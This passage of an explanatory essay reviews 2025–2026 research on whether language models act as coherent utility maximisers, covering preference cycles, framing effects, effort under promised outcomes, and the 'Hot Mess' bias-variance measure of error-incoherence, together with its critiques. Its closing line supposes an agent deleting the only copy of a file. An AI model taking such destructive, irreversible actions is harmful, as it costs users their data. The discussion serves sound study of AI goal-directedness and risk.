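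Like the all-or-nothing scores in arithmetic, this test turns a small error rate into a high failure rate, so Mazeika's nearly cycle-free rankings and Ajayi's frequent reversals can both be right. The test can also be too lenient, because a model that always chose the first option would win half its comparisons on every rung and pass perfectly. Even so, the mid-sized model did best of the three, which is hard to explain if coherence comes from scale. Letting a model reason helped at every size.

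GPT-4o's apparent preferences also depend on how a choice is worded, whereas an ideal agent would treat two wordings of the same choice alike. One reader of Mazeika's paper repeated an experiment in which GPT-4o had seemed to value one atheist's life as much as 5.9 Christians' lives. When each option also stated who would die, the ratio fell to 1.4.

Judgments about money can fail a similar check. If a model values one offer at $500 to a customer and another at $400, it should set the compensation for swapping the first for the second at $100. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) concluded that a single stable utility function in dollars couldn't account for models' average answers about both value and compensation. This rules out a simple kind of utility, in which an extra dollar is always worth the same, but not more complicated kinds.

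*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Yujun Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) poses a more serious challenge. Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. They promised that if the work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. AI judges compared the results without seeing the promise.

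| Comparison | Share of wins for the first |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for extra effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models could do better work when someone urged them to, but promising them an outcome they preferred made no reliable difference. An expected-utility maximiser that believed the promise and cared about the outcome would have tried harder for a better one. Perhaps the models didn't believe the promise, or training had taught them to serve the user equally well whatever the outcome. Either way, utilities fitted to their choices didn't predict their effort, as a theory of ideal choice would need them to.

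### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at what models do when they go wrong. They ran the same model on the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right answer, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. If the right answer is 100, a model that always answers 110 has a squared bias of 100 and no variance. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has no bias and a variance of 100. The researchers defined "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error, so it is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

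They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer. Such questions are usually harder, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate, but more of their error came from variance.

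*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the second result. On some questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the answers, while a long one can support any of them. If so, long attempts would give more varied answers because of the questions, regardless of the model.

The results on size were less clear. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions and higher error-incoherence on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that steps repeatedly towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew.

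A rising share of variance is compatible with less variance overall, as these invented figures show:

| Model | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60 | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| Large | 5 | 15 | 20 | 75% |

The blogger RobertM objects in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the large model is more consistent in the ordinary sense, yet scores as more incoherent. He adds that a rock would be perfectly coherent by the paper's definition. He also argues that larger models were no more incoherent than smaller ones in most of the experiments. In reply, the paper's side accepted that the word "coherence" had confused readers and that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligent AI.

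*Utility Engineering* and *The Hot Mess of AI* mostly measure different things. Mazeika's team asked whether a model's choices fit one ranking of outcomes, while Hägele's asked whether a model makes the same errors each time it attempts a task. A coding agent could always prefer a working program to a broken one yet introduce a different bug on each attempt, so it would look coherent in the first study but not in the second.

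The results on reasoning may also seem to conflict only because they come from different comparisons. Ajayi and colleagues compared models with reasoning switched on and off, whereas Hägele's main result comes from comparing attempts that happened to be long or short. When Hägele's team instead gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for all but one of them. Averaging several attempts reduced it more. In the invented example, averaging five answers from the large model would cut its variance from 15 to 3 and its error-incoherence to 38%.

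Hägele and colleagues take their findings as a reason to doubt that advanced AI will pursue any stable goal. But a theory of ideal choice can accommodate errors more easily when they are mostly variance. If bias keeps falling faster than variance, a model's average answer approaches the ideal one, and theorists could describe its behaviour as ideal choice plus noise. The noise may need more than one explanation. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that Hägele and colleagues' measure of incoherence combines failures with different causes and remedies.

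Averaging across runs is also less useful for an agent carrying out a task than for a model answering questions. Small random errors can accumulate over a long task, and averaging can't restore a file after an agent has deleted the only copy.
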